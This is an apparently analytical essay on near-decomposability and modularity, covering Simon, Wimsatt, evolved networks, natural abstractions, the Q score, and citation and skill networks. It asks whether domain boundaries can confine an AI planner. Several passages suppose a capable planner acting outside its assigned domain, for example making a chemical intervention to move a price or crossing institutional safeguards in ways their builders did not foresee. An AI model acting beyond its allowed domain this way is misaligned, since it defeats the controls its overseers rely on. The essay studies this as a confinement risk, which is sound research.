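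The sciences also do not divide the world in the way Simon's theory requires. Each cubicle in his building belongs to exactly one room, which allows the coefficients to be arranged in blocks. Fodor argued that the kinds of the special sciences cross-classify the things that physics describes. A vial of enzyme, for example, is a chemical sample, a product with a price and somebody's legal property. If an AI ships the vial, the shipment is a chemical event and a commercial one at the same time, so the AI has not crossed a weak link from chemistry into commerce.

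Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, find near-decomposability in particular mechanisms. A starfish and a star each have parts that have parts of their own, but the two sets of levels don't correspond. Povich and Craver think it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus (a part of the brain) is at a higher or lower level than a horse, since neither belongs to a mechanism that contains the other. They reject the picture of nature as a stack of layers with one science for each, because cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells, and many theories span several levels. The name of the science that studies a system is therefore a poor guide to its weak couplings, and finding them means examining the system that the AI will act on.

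Autonomy does limit what a planner has to know. A planner forecasting prices can usually leave out chemistry, as economists do. But if its task is to change a price, a chemical action may be the easiest way to do it.

### Boundaries that people maintain

Cartwright's work gives more support to boundaries that people build and maintain. A battery works only while its casing is intact, and the stroke sensors work only inside their metal room. Cartwright also counts the solar system as a nomological machine, and it needs no maintenance because its great distance from other stars shields it. But in the domains where people want AI systems to work, the shields are mostly institutions and equipment. Cartwright notes that the links she has studied most closely in physics, between a property and what it tends to bring about, all seem to be universal. She thinks such links in social science are more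 likely to depend on particular institutional and political arrangements.

Banking is a domain of this kind. One customer's shopping does not change another customer's balance, because passwords, auditors and courts keep the accounts separate. An economist can rely on this regularity, but it would disappear if people stopped enforcing it. People can inspect and strengthen the boundaries they maintain, whereas they can do little about a natural coupling that turns out to be stronger than expected. But maintained boundaries cost money, and they work best against the disturbances their builders had in mind. The hospital's metal room keeps out stray magnetism from passing trams, but not a technician with a magnet in his pocket. A planner with something to gain on the other side of a boundary is more like the technician, because it may cross in a way the builders did not plan for.

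## Are the boundaries in the world or in our models of it?

Simon had a doubt about his own theory because people cope with complex things by dividing them up, and so might find nearly decomposable systems everywhere even if such systems are rare. His example was drawing a face. Most people start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, then details such as pupils, until they run out of anatomical knowledge. A memory organized this way can store how an eye relates to the nose, but not how an eyelash relates to a nostril. People tend to lose that sort of detail, which is why an untrained person's drawing looks different from an artist's.

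Simon wrote that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He declined to settle whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth", since complex things assemble faster from stable parts, as in his parable of the watchmakers.

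Simon kept this view for decades. *Simon on complexity*, a commentary on the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, notes that he added material on chaos but did not change his position on near-decomposability. The commentary suggests that many complexity researchers would probably now reject that position for social processes. It also suggests that in the uprisings of 2011, a broken phone chain or one leader's defection might have changed the course of a city's protests. If so, describing the city by a few averages, such as unemployment and police strength, would have left out a detail that affected the outcome.

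### What makes evolved networks modular

The watchmaker argument doesn't explain why the links between stable parts stay weak. Biologists have studied this question by simulating evolution. They call a network modular if its nodes form subsystems in roughly Simon's sense.

Evolution does not produce modules automatically. *Evolution of Modularity*, an essay based on a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, contrasts organisms, which are modular at many scales, with the products of genetic algorithms. These programs imitate evolution by mutating candidate designs and keeping the best, but the resulting designs are usually not modular.

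Nadav Kashtan and Alon looked for the cause of modularity in 2005 by evolving logic circuits. When they kept the goal fixed, the circuits that evolved were not modular. They then changed a small part of the goal every 20 generations. For example, a circuit might first have to report whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w, and later whether x differs from y *or* z differs from w. Only the way of combining the two comparisons changes. Under these "modularly varying goals", the circuits evolved a module for each subtask. They also reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal, even though their own goal kept changing. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

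These results favour the view that boundaries come from the world, because the circuits' modules matched divisions in the problems they had to solve. *Evolution of Modularity* gives examples from nature. An animal's food can change while its need for oxygen stays the same, and animals have separate organs for digestion and breathing. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, do a job that hardly ever varies, and most of their pieces have no obvious function of their own.

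Evidence from wild organisms is weaker. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* compared bacteria from different habitats, and biologists have cited it as showing that those from more variable habitats have more modular metabolisms. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later called this link into question. Modules may also have other causes. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that they arise when an organism must gain new patterns of gene activity while keeping the old ones, as when different parts of a body develop differently.

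In a different experiment, *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), modules emerged without any change in the goal. Small networks evolved to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" both contained an object, and each network was tested on all 256 possible patterns. In one version, only correct answers improved a network's chance of reproducing. In the other, short and sparse connections also helped, although this second criterion affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each version ran 50 times, for 25,000 generations each time.

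In the table, Q measures modularity by comparing the number of links inside modules with the number expected in a random network. To test adaptation, the experimenters took networks that performed perfectly and moved them to a new task with the same subproblems, such as reporting an object on *either* side.

| Measure | Selected for performance only | Selected for performance and cheap connections |
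|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Connection costs seem to have a similar effect on hierarchy. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks without such costs did not become hierarchical, even when their task was. With the costs, they evolved both modules and a hierarchy of modules.

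Part of Clune and colleagues' experiment supports Simon's doubt. They gave networks a task with no natural halves, reporting whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from every pixel. Networks penalized for connections still became more modular than those that weren't, though less so than on the task with two halves. Penalizing connections can therefore create divisions that do not exist in the problem. Connections in the brain use energy and space and add delay, so human thinking may be more compartmentalized than the world it represents. However, the experiment measured only wiring, and a modular brain could still represent a highly interconnected world accurately.

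It also suggests that modules help the search for a good design more than they improve the design itself. Clune and colleagues found networks with perfect scores at every level of modularity, and they mention a common view that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one. Modular designs do better in practice because a mutation in one module does less damage elsewhere, so evolution can improve the modules one at a time. An optimizer that can add connections with little penalty and has enough computing power to search for whole designs would need that advantage less.

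### Where levels run together

To say that a boundary is in the world, we need a way to tell real things from products of our methods. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, proposes robustness as the test. Something is probably real if people can detect it in several independent ways. If each of three methods has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000.

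His example of a failure is the mesosome, which biologists once took for a new kind of structure inside bacteria. It showed up under the electron microscope after various treatments, but its size and number depended on how biologists had prepared the cells, which should not happen with a real part of the cell. Most biologists now think the preparation produced it. Several methods can thus agree on a boundary because they share a flaw.

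Wimsatt thinks many levels of organization, such as atoms, molecules and cells, pass this test, but he argues that levels become less distinct as systems get more complex. Larger things have more properties through which other things can affect them, and some things connect levels directly. The human eye, for instance, can detect a single photon, so a microscopic event can affect what a person does.

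Where levels overlap too much, Wimsatt describes systems by perspectives instead. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are three perspectives on an organism. Each divides the organism into different parts, and it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features are composed of physiological processes or the other way round. Each perspective has problems that can be solved within it alone, so he says that perspectives divide problems among them in a nearly decomposable way, even though they don't divide the organism among them.

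This division also fails when too many problems need several perspectives at once. Researchers then disagree about which field a problem belongs to and how to divide the system into parts. Wimsatt calls the result a causal thicket. A thicket seems to have a shape from each side, but nobody can say where one part ends and the next begins. He thinks most of psychology and social life is like this, with only occasional patches of order. He also grants that the confusion may come from "the way the world is" or from badly organized concepts, and that it is harder to tell which inside a thicket.

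Wimsatt asks whether thickets should be the normal case, since a well-insulated level would be a rare accident if causal links were random. He answers that we could not survive in such a universe, and that ours has a remarkable amount of order. But the order we observe may reflect a selection effect, since creatures like us can only exist where there is enough order to survive.

He tentatively adds that behaviour seems to become regular again at scales above the ecosystem. This may be because planets and stars have no predators or parasites, which look for any regularity they can exploit and evolve to be unpredictable themselves. If he is right, boundaries are clearest where nothing exploits them.

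*The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (Potochnik and McGill, 2012) goes further and rejects universal, discrete levels. Tissues contain large molecules that hold their cells together, and ecosystems contain loose molecules of waste as well as organisms. Ecology textbooks usually describe a simpler hierarchy, in which cells make up tissues, organisms make up populations, and populations make up communities. Interactions skip levels too. One animal can affect another through a molecule (a pheromone), through a cell (a sperm), or by eating it.

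A property can also depend on things at many levels. Some fish hide by looking like a fallen leaf. This camouflage depends on the fish's pigment cells and body shape, but also on the leaf litter in the stream and on predators that hunt by sight, so someone who studied only the fish would not find it.

Potochnik and McGill recommend that scientists think about scale instead, meaning the area or length of time that a study covers. They describe two bird species that compete for nesting sites. In plots about 10 metres across, there are fewer of one species where there are more of the other. In areas about 10 kilometres across, the two species are common in the same places, because both prefer coniferous forest. An ecologist would draw opposite conclusions about how the two species' numbers are related, depending on the size of the plots.

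Which groups matter also depends on the question. Oaks produce most of their acorns in occasional bumper years, and Potochnik and McGill suggest that this evolved partly because squirrels eat the acorns. One squirrel eats too little to matter to a large tree, so the relevant units are a single oak and a population of squirrels. For a study of how fast both species move north as the climate warms, their difference in size hardly matters, because they spread at similar rates.

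The units in these examples depend on the question, but they are not arbitrary. Once an ecologist asks why oaks have bumper years, facts about appetites and acorns determine which groups matter. A much more intelligent ecologist with the same question might choose the same groups, while an AI with a different goal might choose others even if it understood forests no better. The objection therefore undermines the idea of one set of boundaries that every planner will respect, but leaves open whether planners with the same task would choose the same ones.

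### Boundaries that observers miss

Observers can also miss a real and useful division. An aggregation sorts a system's variables into groups and finds one combined quantity for each group, so that the future values of these quantities can be predicted from their current values alone. The mean temperatures of the two rooms in the earlier example are such quantities. Kreinovich and Shpak (2006), in *Aggregability is NP-Hard*, proved that detecting whether such groups exist is NP-hard, like the graph-colouring puzzles mentioned earlier. It is NP-hard even for linear systems with only two groups, when the observer knows one variable that must count towards its group's quantity.

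Their proof hides a number puzzle inside a system of equations. The puzzle is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and the target 11. The corresponding system has five variables, which change at each step as follows:

a becomes a + 3z

b becomes b + 5z

c becomes c + 8z

d becomes d − 11z

z becomes a + b + c + d − 3z

The total a + c + d never changes, although every variable depends on z and z depends on all of them, because 3 + 8 − 11 = 0 and the influences of z cancel. The other total, b + z, becomes twice itself plus a + c + d. These two totals therefore describe the system exactly, but finding them required noticing that 3 and 8 add up to 11. With 100 numbers there are about 10³⁰ selections to consider, and no known method avoids a search of that kind in every case.

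The difficulty comes from finding separate groups. Kreinovich and Shpak show that once an observer knows the groups, it is easy to calculate how to combine the variables. It is also easy if the groups may overlap, because the system's eigenvectors then supply the combinations. But each of those combinations can include every variable, so they don't mark any boundaries.

This theorem concerns exact aggregation in the worst case, and the strong links in the example happen to cancel. Subsystems in Simon's sense are often easier to find because their parts settle together before the whole does, as in Meyer and Wessell's method for clustering data. People are therefore more likely to have missed hidden divisions like the one in the example. A better modeller might find some of these and draw *more* boundaries than we do, in unfamiliar places.

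### Do different minds find the same summaries?

John Wentworth, whose conversation inspired the dialogue on goal-directedness, argues that boundaries are mostly in the world. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, a short summary of most physical systems contains nearly everything about the system that matters far away, whether in space, in time, or across many causal steps. He also hypothesizes that a wide variety of minds, including human ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

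The argument resembles the children's game of passing a whispered message down a line. Suppose that each person passes on a yes or a no, and gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time. After n people, the answer is right with probability

(1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2

Suppose a yes-or-no message passes down a line of people, each with a 1 per cent chance of reversing it. The chance that the message is still correct is 91 per cent after 10 people, 57 per cent after 100, and almost exactly 50 per cent after 500. If nobody makes a mistake, the message survives a line of any length. Wentworth proved a general version of this in 2021, called the "telephone theorem": as information passes through successive stages, it ends up either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

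In a gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules, while the total energy and the number of molecules stay the same. A distant observer can therefore learn about the energy but not about any one molecule. Different minds would arrive at similar concepts, such as temperature, because no other information reaches them.

Wentworth and David Lorell published a result in 2025 about when two minds can translate each other's summaries. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. The bias is a good summary because either day's tosses are enough to work it out almost exactly, and anyone who knows it learns nothing more about Tuesday's tosses from Monday's. Now suppose another mind uses a different quantity that it can also work out from either day alone. Given the bias, the two days are independent, so a quantity that either day determines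 by itself cannot vary. The bias must therefore determine that quantity. If the two days are also independent given the other mind's quantity, that quantity determines the bias in turn, and each mind can translate the other's summary into its own.

The proof assumes that both minds make the same predictions and divide the data into the same parts. A better modeller makes better predictions, so the result does not cover the case where one mind models the world better than the other, which matters most for confinement. The proof also does not establish how many systems have such summaries.

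The best evidence comes from comparing neural networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which things are similar, although one kind had learned from text and the other from images. They proposed that models are converging on a shared representation of reality. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they could not say how much of the gap was noise. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that larger networks can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours.

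Even real agreement between models trained on text and models trained on photographs would not settle whether the boundaries are in the world. People wrote the text and took the photographs, so both kinds of model may have learned human divisions. Agreement among models trained on raw measurements that nobody had sorted into human categories would be stronger evidence.

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theory's main claims lacked precise definitions and proofs. They also objected that the telephone theorem concerns an infinite limit, whereas real minds deal with finite distances and approximations. In the whispering game, for example, a listener 100 people away can still guess the message better than chance, and a mind that combined thousands of such faint signals could recover a detail that others had given up on.

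The telephone theorem also offers only limited reassurance about isolation, because information survives over long distances if something conserves it. Digital networks conserve a password sent across the world, just as a gas conserves its total energy. A mind that learned all the natural summaries of modern life would therefore know about many strong links between distant places.

### What a better modeller would do

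If a boundary reflects human limits, because the links across it were too intricate for people to follow, a better modeller would find those links and gain from using them. It would gain more as it improved, so confinement would work worst for the most capable systems. If the boundary reflects the world, a better modeller would draw it in the same place, because information from the other side would not improve its predictions. It might still cross the boundary to change something, but better understanding alone would give it no reason to.

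The evidence supports different answers for different boundaries. The insulation between two rooms and the gap between chemistry and undiscovered particles pass Wimsatt's test, since people can confirm them by independent methods. The divisions of psychology and social life, where an AI running a business would have to work, look much less secure.

An experiment could test whether a particular boundary is in the world or in our models of it. A researcher would train models of increasing size to predict what happens on one side of the boundary. Half of them would get detailed data from that side and only a summary of the other, such as an average. The rest would get detailed data from both sides. The researcher would then measure how much the extra detail reduces the prediction error, and whether this reduction grows with model size.

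In the two-room building, the benefit would stay close to zero however large the model was, because the arrangement of heat inside room B hardly affects room A. The benefit would depend on the model, however, if two computers produced random-looking numbers from the same secret rule and starting value. Data from one computer would not help a small model predict the other's numbers, but a model that worked out the rule could predict the second list perfectly from the first. The apparent boundary between the computers would therefore come from the small model's limits.

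If the benefit grows with model size, that would therefore be good evidence that a boundary is partly in our models. A flat benefit would be weaker evidence that the boundary is in the world, because the benefit would also stay flat with the two computers until some model was large enough to find the rule.

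## How modular are science, work and knowledge when measured?

Researchers have drawn many boundaries from data, using records of who cites whom, which skills jobs require and which parts of a machine depend on one another. They often judge the result by Q, a modularity score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004 and that Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks. Networks with no real boundaries can also have a high Q, so a high Q is not proof of the weak coupling that Simon described.

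### How Q works

Q compares two shares of a network's links. One is the share that lies inside groups. The other is the share that would lie inside them, on average, if somebody rewired the network at random and left every node with the same number of links. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the difference as

Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

where L is the number of links in the network, l_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the number of link ends in group s. The network has 2L link ends, so a random link has both its ends in group s with a probability of about (d_s/2L)².

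Take two triangles joined by one link, so that L = 7. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, six from its own links and one from the link to the other triangle. Treating the triangles as two groups gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

Treating all six nodes as one group gives a Q of zero. According to *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012), researchers in practice may accept a network as modular once Q is above 0.25 or 0.3, so the two triangles would count as modular.

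### Why a high Q proves less than it seems to

Q depends heavily on how many groups there are. A network of m equal groups with no links between them has Q = 1 − 1/m, so two isolated groups score only 0.5. Many networks with plenty of links between groups score higher.

Random networks can also score well. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, so a node has about four links. Dividing the nodes into seven groups without looking at the links puts about eight links inside each group. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that a search for the best division typically finds one with about 36 links inside each group, which gives a Q of about 0.5 even though the links are random.

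A plain ring, with each node linked only to its two neighbours, scores even higher. Guimerà and colleagues show that its maximum Q is about 1 − 2/√S for S nodes, or 0.98 for 10,000 nodes. No part of the ring stands out as a group, and one could cut it anywhere.

| Network and division | Q | Share of links between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0.36 | 14% |
| Random network of 200 nodes, seven groups | about 0.5 | 37% |
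| Two equal groups with no link between them | 0.50 | 0% |
| Ring of 10,000 nodes, cut into 100 arcs | 0.98 | 1% |

More than a third of the random network's links run between groups, yet its Q is about the same as that of two groups that cannot affect each other. Guimerà and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a network's Q with that of random networks instead of with zero.

Maximizing Q can also merge groups that are plainly separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, groups whose members all link to one another. Each clique has five members and a single link to the next clique. Treating each clique as its own group gives a Q of 0.876, but merging them in pairs raises it to 0.888. Merging two groups raises Q whenever they have more links between them than the random rewiring would produce on average. In this ring that average is 0.73, so a single link is enough.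 In a ring of 20 such cliques it would be 1.1, and the cliques would stay separate. Whether two neighboring cliques are merged therefore depends on how many other cliques are in the ring, even if the links around those two stay the same.

Several different divisions can also have nearly the same score. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) show this in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* with a ring of 24 cliques, where merging any one neighbouring pair changes Q by less than 0.001. There are millions of ways to merge neighbours. In three real networks of chemical reactions in cells, they found that high-scoring divisions could have different nodes in their largest groups. A researcher who publishes only the best division may be reporting boundaries that another run of the program would have put elsewhere.

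### Citation maps of science

If the sciences are nearly decomposable, papers should mostly cite papers in their own field. In *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007) tested this with 6,128 journals and about 6.4 million citations from articles published in 2004. They imagined a reader who follows citations at random from journal to journal and, instead of using Q, looked for the division of journals that allows the shortest description of her path. Similarly, different cities can reuse the same street names, which keeps addresses short as long as most journeys stay within one city.

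This method found 88 fields without an official list of subjects. Molecular biology has 723 journals, and the reader spends 26 per cent of her time there. Tribology, the study of friction, has seven journals. The fields form a U, with the social sciences at one end, engineering at the other, and medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics in between. Psychology and physics hardly cite each other but are connected through the fields between them.

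These fields are real in the sense that the reader usually stays in the same one from one step to the next. She leaves economics at 12 per cent of her steps and general medicine at 30 per cent. If those rates hold at every step, her chance of staying for ten steps in a row is 28 per cent in economics and 3 per cent in general medicine. The fields are only loosely separate compared with the blocks in Courtois's matrix, which illustrated the Simon–Ando theorem. There, the chance of leaving a block was at most 0.1 per cent per step.

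Two choices about which data to include also make the fields look more separate. Rosvall and Bergstrom left out *Science*, *Nature* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, because few people who read the physics in such journals also read the biomedicine. They also counted only citations to the previous five years. Both choices suit a map of current research, but the second hides how much fields rely on older work. Mathematics is not central on the map, although they point out that all the natural sciences depend on it.

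*The conservative turn in science* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of 56 million papers and 816 million citations. It sorts the papers into 252 subfields and finds at least one citation between 98 per cent of all possible pairs of subfields. In 1960, about half of the pairs that span two broad domains, such as the social and the physical sciences, had no citations between them. Almost all of these pairs now have some, but the typical link has hardly become stronger.

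This looks like Simon's matrix, with small numbers almost everywhere outside the blocks. But a subfield with enough weak links to others is not isolated, as in the building with 101 rooms. The counts also depend on the method, because a paper can belong to up to three subfields and one citation counts once for every pair of subfields it connects. Only 19 per cent of the resulting counts come from citations between papers with no subfield in common, and that share has fallen steadily since 1960. Many of the counts between subfields therefore come from papers that belong to both.

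Another recent map has sharper boundaries, partly because of how it was built. *Citation importance-aware document representation learning for large-scale science mapping* (2025) sorts 33 million documents into 101,022 topics. It links each document to the 20 others with the most similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a language model trained to separate important citations from routine ones. In this network, two neighbours of a document are also linked to each other 16 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in the raw citation network. The average path between two documents is 7.9 links, compared with 5.4 in the raw network. Keeping only the 20 closest neighbours makes topics easier to see, but it removes most of the weak links that matter for confinement.

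The boundaries also depend on who draws them and when:

- In the official subject scheme of the Scopus database, 23 per cent of journals come under medicine, whereas *Periodical embeddings uncover hidden interdisciplinary patterns in the subject classification scheme* (2025) finds no citation-based group with more than 6 per cent. The two schemes often conflict at the edges of fields, for example between veterinary science and agriculture.
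- Research on black holes, which most people would call one subject, splits into 13 groups with a Q of 0.67 in *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025).
- *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) reports that the literature behind a new research area becomes less modular as the area emerges.

### Skills and tasks

Data on occupations seem closer to the question, since an AI would be doing tasks rather than citing papers. In 2018, Ahmad Alabdulkareem, Morgan Frank and colleagues used O*NET, a US government database that rates how important each of many skills is to each occupation. They linked two skills if the occupations that rely heavily on one also tend to rely on the other. The skills fell into two large groups, one social and cognitive, the other sensory and physical. Workers who changed jobs tended to move to occupations with similar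 skills, so the gap between the groups is an obstacle for people.

It is an obstacle because retraining takes a person years, but it may not take an AI as long. A link in this network also means only that the same jobs use both skills. An architect and a bricklayer have few skills in common, so a map of skills would put them far apart. Yet the work of each strongly affects the work of the other. For example, if the architect draws a wall in the wrong place, the bricklayer will build it there.

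In recent work on automation, Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues look instead at the order of tasks. They model a job as a sequence of steps and argue that AI is most useful where it can do several consecutive steps, because a person then has to check only the last one. Suppose AI can do three of a job's five steps, and each check takes five minutes. The worker spends five minutes checking if the three steps are consecutive, but fifteen if they alternate with human steps. Two jobs that require the same skills can therefore be divided between people and AI quite differently.

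Today's boundaries between occupations may not confine an AI, because employers grouped tasks into jobs partly to suit what one person can learn and do. If an AI can carry a piece of work across occupations without handing it over, employers have a reason to let it.

### Dependencies between the parts of a design

Engineers record dependencies, which are closer to cause and effect, in a design structure matrix. Each row and column stands for a part, and a mark means that one part depends on the other. If the parts form modules, the marks gather in blocks along the diagonal, as in Simon's building.

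Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles published such a matrix in 2003 for a large jet engine with 54 components in eight systems. They classed six systems as modular because each had most of its outside connections with only a few other systems. The other two, which included the controls and external pipework, had connections throughout the engine. This arrangement is common in engineered things. A designer can keep the fan apart from the turbine, but some part has to coordinate them, and that part connects to nearly everything.

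Software allows a more exact count. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin (2006) measured the share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files, and called the average across all files the propagation cost. Indirect dependencies can make it much higher than it would be if only direct links counted. If five files form a chain, each using the next, only four of the 20 ordered pairs have a direct dependency, but ten have a direct or indirect one.

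They found a propagation cost of about 5 per cent for the Linux operating system and about 17 per cent for the Mozilla web browser, which had about as many files. Mozilla's developers then reorganized the code to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to below 3 per cent within months. People can thus create weak coupling in software quickly, and they could presumably lose it as quickly. The measure includes only the dependencies written in the code. Two programs with no such dependencies can still slow each other down by competing for memory on the same computer.

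### Measuring near-decomposability in Simon's sense

None of these measurements tests Simon's two propositions, which concern how a system changes over time. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, tries to test them on 139 industries in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Yang measures the strength of the link from one industry to another by how much of the first industry's product the second uses per unit of its own output.

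Yang sorts these links into five classes by strength. The strongest class, 0.3 and above, joins 41 of the industries into 12 groups. Yang then treats each group as a single node, and the next class, from 0.19 to 0.3, joins these nodes and some other industries into larger groups. After five rounds, all the industries belong to one network. This order follows Simon's account of how complex things form, starting with the strongest bonds.

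To see how changes spread, Yang calculates the effect of a 10 per cent rise in the price of farm products. An industry that uses 0.2 units of farm products per unit of output raises its own price by 10 × 0.2 = 2 per cent. Industries that buy from it raise their prices in the same way, and the chain stops when the next increase is below 0.1 per cent. Prices rise by an average of 4.47 per cent in the first group of seven industries. That average then passes to the next group, where the mean rise is 2.51 per cent, and then to a third, where it is 0.124 per cent. The calculation ends there, with only 18 of the 139 industries affected.

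Yang's method partly produces this result, so it supports natural boundaries less strongly than it appears to. Suppose an industry outside the 18 uses 0.05 units of farm products per unit of output. The price rise should directly add 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent to its price, five times the cut-off. But the procedure averages the shock over the third group before passing it through the weak links, so this industry responds only to the group's average, which adds 0.124 × 0.05, or about 0.006 per cent.

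Yang set the limits between the classes by trial and error, until the groups described the problem satisfactorily, and acknowledges that this is somewhat subjective. The price changes are also calculated rather than observed, and Yang plans to compare them with real ones. Until that comparison is made, the work usefully describes an economy in Simon's terms but does not test whether the economy behaves as he expected.

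### What a direct measurement would need

Citations record who used whose knowledge, and skill networks record which skills occur in the same jobs. Neither measures how much an action in one domain affects another. For example, the cyanide process for extracting gold would have raised prices even if economists had never cited chemists. Zhang and colleagues note that citations also miss collaboration, informal exchange and researchers who move between fields, and partly reflect habit.

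To learn whether a planner has a reason to leave its domain, we would have to compare what it can achieve by acting inside and outside. Let A be the planner's domain and B another one. For a budget b and a period T, the quantity we need is

R = (largest improvement in A's result from spending b in B) / (largest improvement from spending b in A)

where both improvements occur within T. If R is far below 1 for every other domain, the planner has little to gain by leaving. Consider a baker for whom £1,000 spent on better recipes adds at most £3,000 to yearly sales. If £1,000 spent on persuading the council to move a bus stop to her door would add £12,000, then R is at least 4, although baking and bus routes would be far apart on any map of skills. A separate measurement, of how much actions in A change results in B, would show the harm that a planner could do to others without leaving A.

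In software, researchers could estimate R by running many copies of a system and changing one thing in each. In an economy, they would have to rely on trials in a few towns, or on accidents such as a flood that closes one supplier. Either way, random trials are better at finding the average effect than the largest one. If 100 randomly chosen actions in B don't affect A, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent of such actions would affect it. To estimate the largest effect, she would have to search for it with roughly the planner's skill and resources.

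## Do the best results in science come from crossing fields?

One argument is that if the best work in one science depends on ideas from other sciences, an AI that excels in that science will not stay inside it. Scientific papers offer some evidence about where skilled people, as opposed to random trials, find their largest results, because each paper's reference list shows which fields it drew on.

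The argument has two steps. The first is that the best results come from crossing fields, a claim researchers have tested on millions of papers. The second, which usually goes unstated, is that a system that looks for ideas in other fields will also act in those fields.

### A conventional core with a few unusual sources

The best-known test is by Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. They took 17.9 million papers, listed every pair of works that each paper cites, and noted which two journals the pair came from. They then shuffled the citations at random, much as in the calculation of Q, to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance. The comparison gives each pair a score:

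z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / (standard deviation after shuffling)

A positive z means that a pair of journals is conventional, and a negative z means that it is unusual. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

A paper's median z measures how conventional it is overall. Its 10th-percentile z reflects its more unusual pairs, and the paper counts as novel if this value is below zero. The table gives the percentage of 1990s papers that became "hits", meaning they were among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years.

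| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| **More conventional than most papers** | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| **Less conventional than most papers** | 5.33% | 2.05% |

In both rows, papers with unusual pairs were hits more often. But conventional papers without unusual pairs had a slightly higher hit rate than unconventional papers with them, and the rate was highest for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. The most successful authors seem to know one area thoroughly and borrow a little from elsewhere.

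*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reproduced the pattern with almost 38 million papers from another database. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans argued in 2014 that differences between disciplines account for part of it, since some fields both cite more widely and collect more citations. However, Uzzi and colleagues found similar results after controlling for field. Their study is also limited as evidence about crossing fields, because many fields routinely borrow from each other, and only 40 per cent of the journal pairs that crossed disciplines were rarer than expected by chance.

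### More hits, more failures and slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, applied a stricter test to 661,643 papers from 2001. They looked for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with few co-cited journals in common. Their example is the discovery that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps switch genes off. The paper reporting this discovery cites 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The discovery led other researchers to study the drug as a cancer treatment.

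Of the papers, 11 per cent contained a new pair. The most novel 1 per cent in each field had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent after 15 years. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of this, a comparable highly novel paper has about a 1.6 per cent chance. Highly novel papers also had 15 per cent higher odds of being among the least cited tenth.

Highly novel papers had 95 per cent higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage within their own field. This weakens the argument about AI, because a system with a task in chemistry needs results that help with chemistry. But citations measure attention, and a field may be slow to accept an idea that works.

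Highly novel papers show signs of such a delay. They were less likely than other papers to be top cited in the first two years, and became more likely only from the fourth year on. Engineers and companies may notice them sooner. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) finds that patents cite novel biomedical papers sooner than they cite other biomedical papers, perhaps because the novel ones cover less crowded topics.

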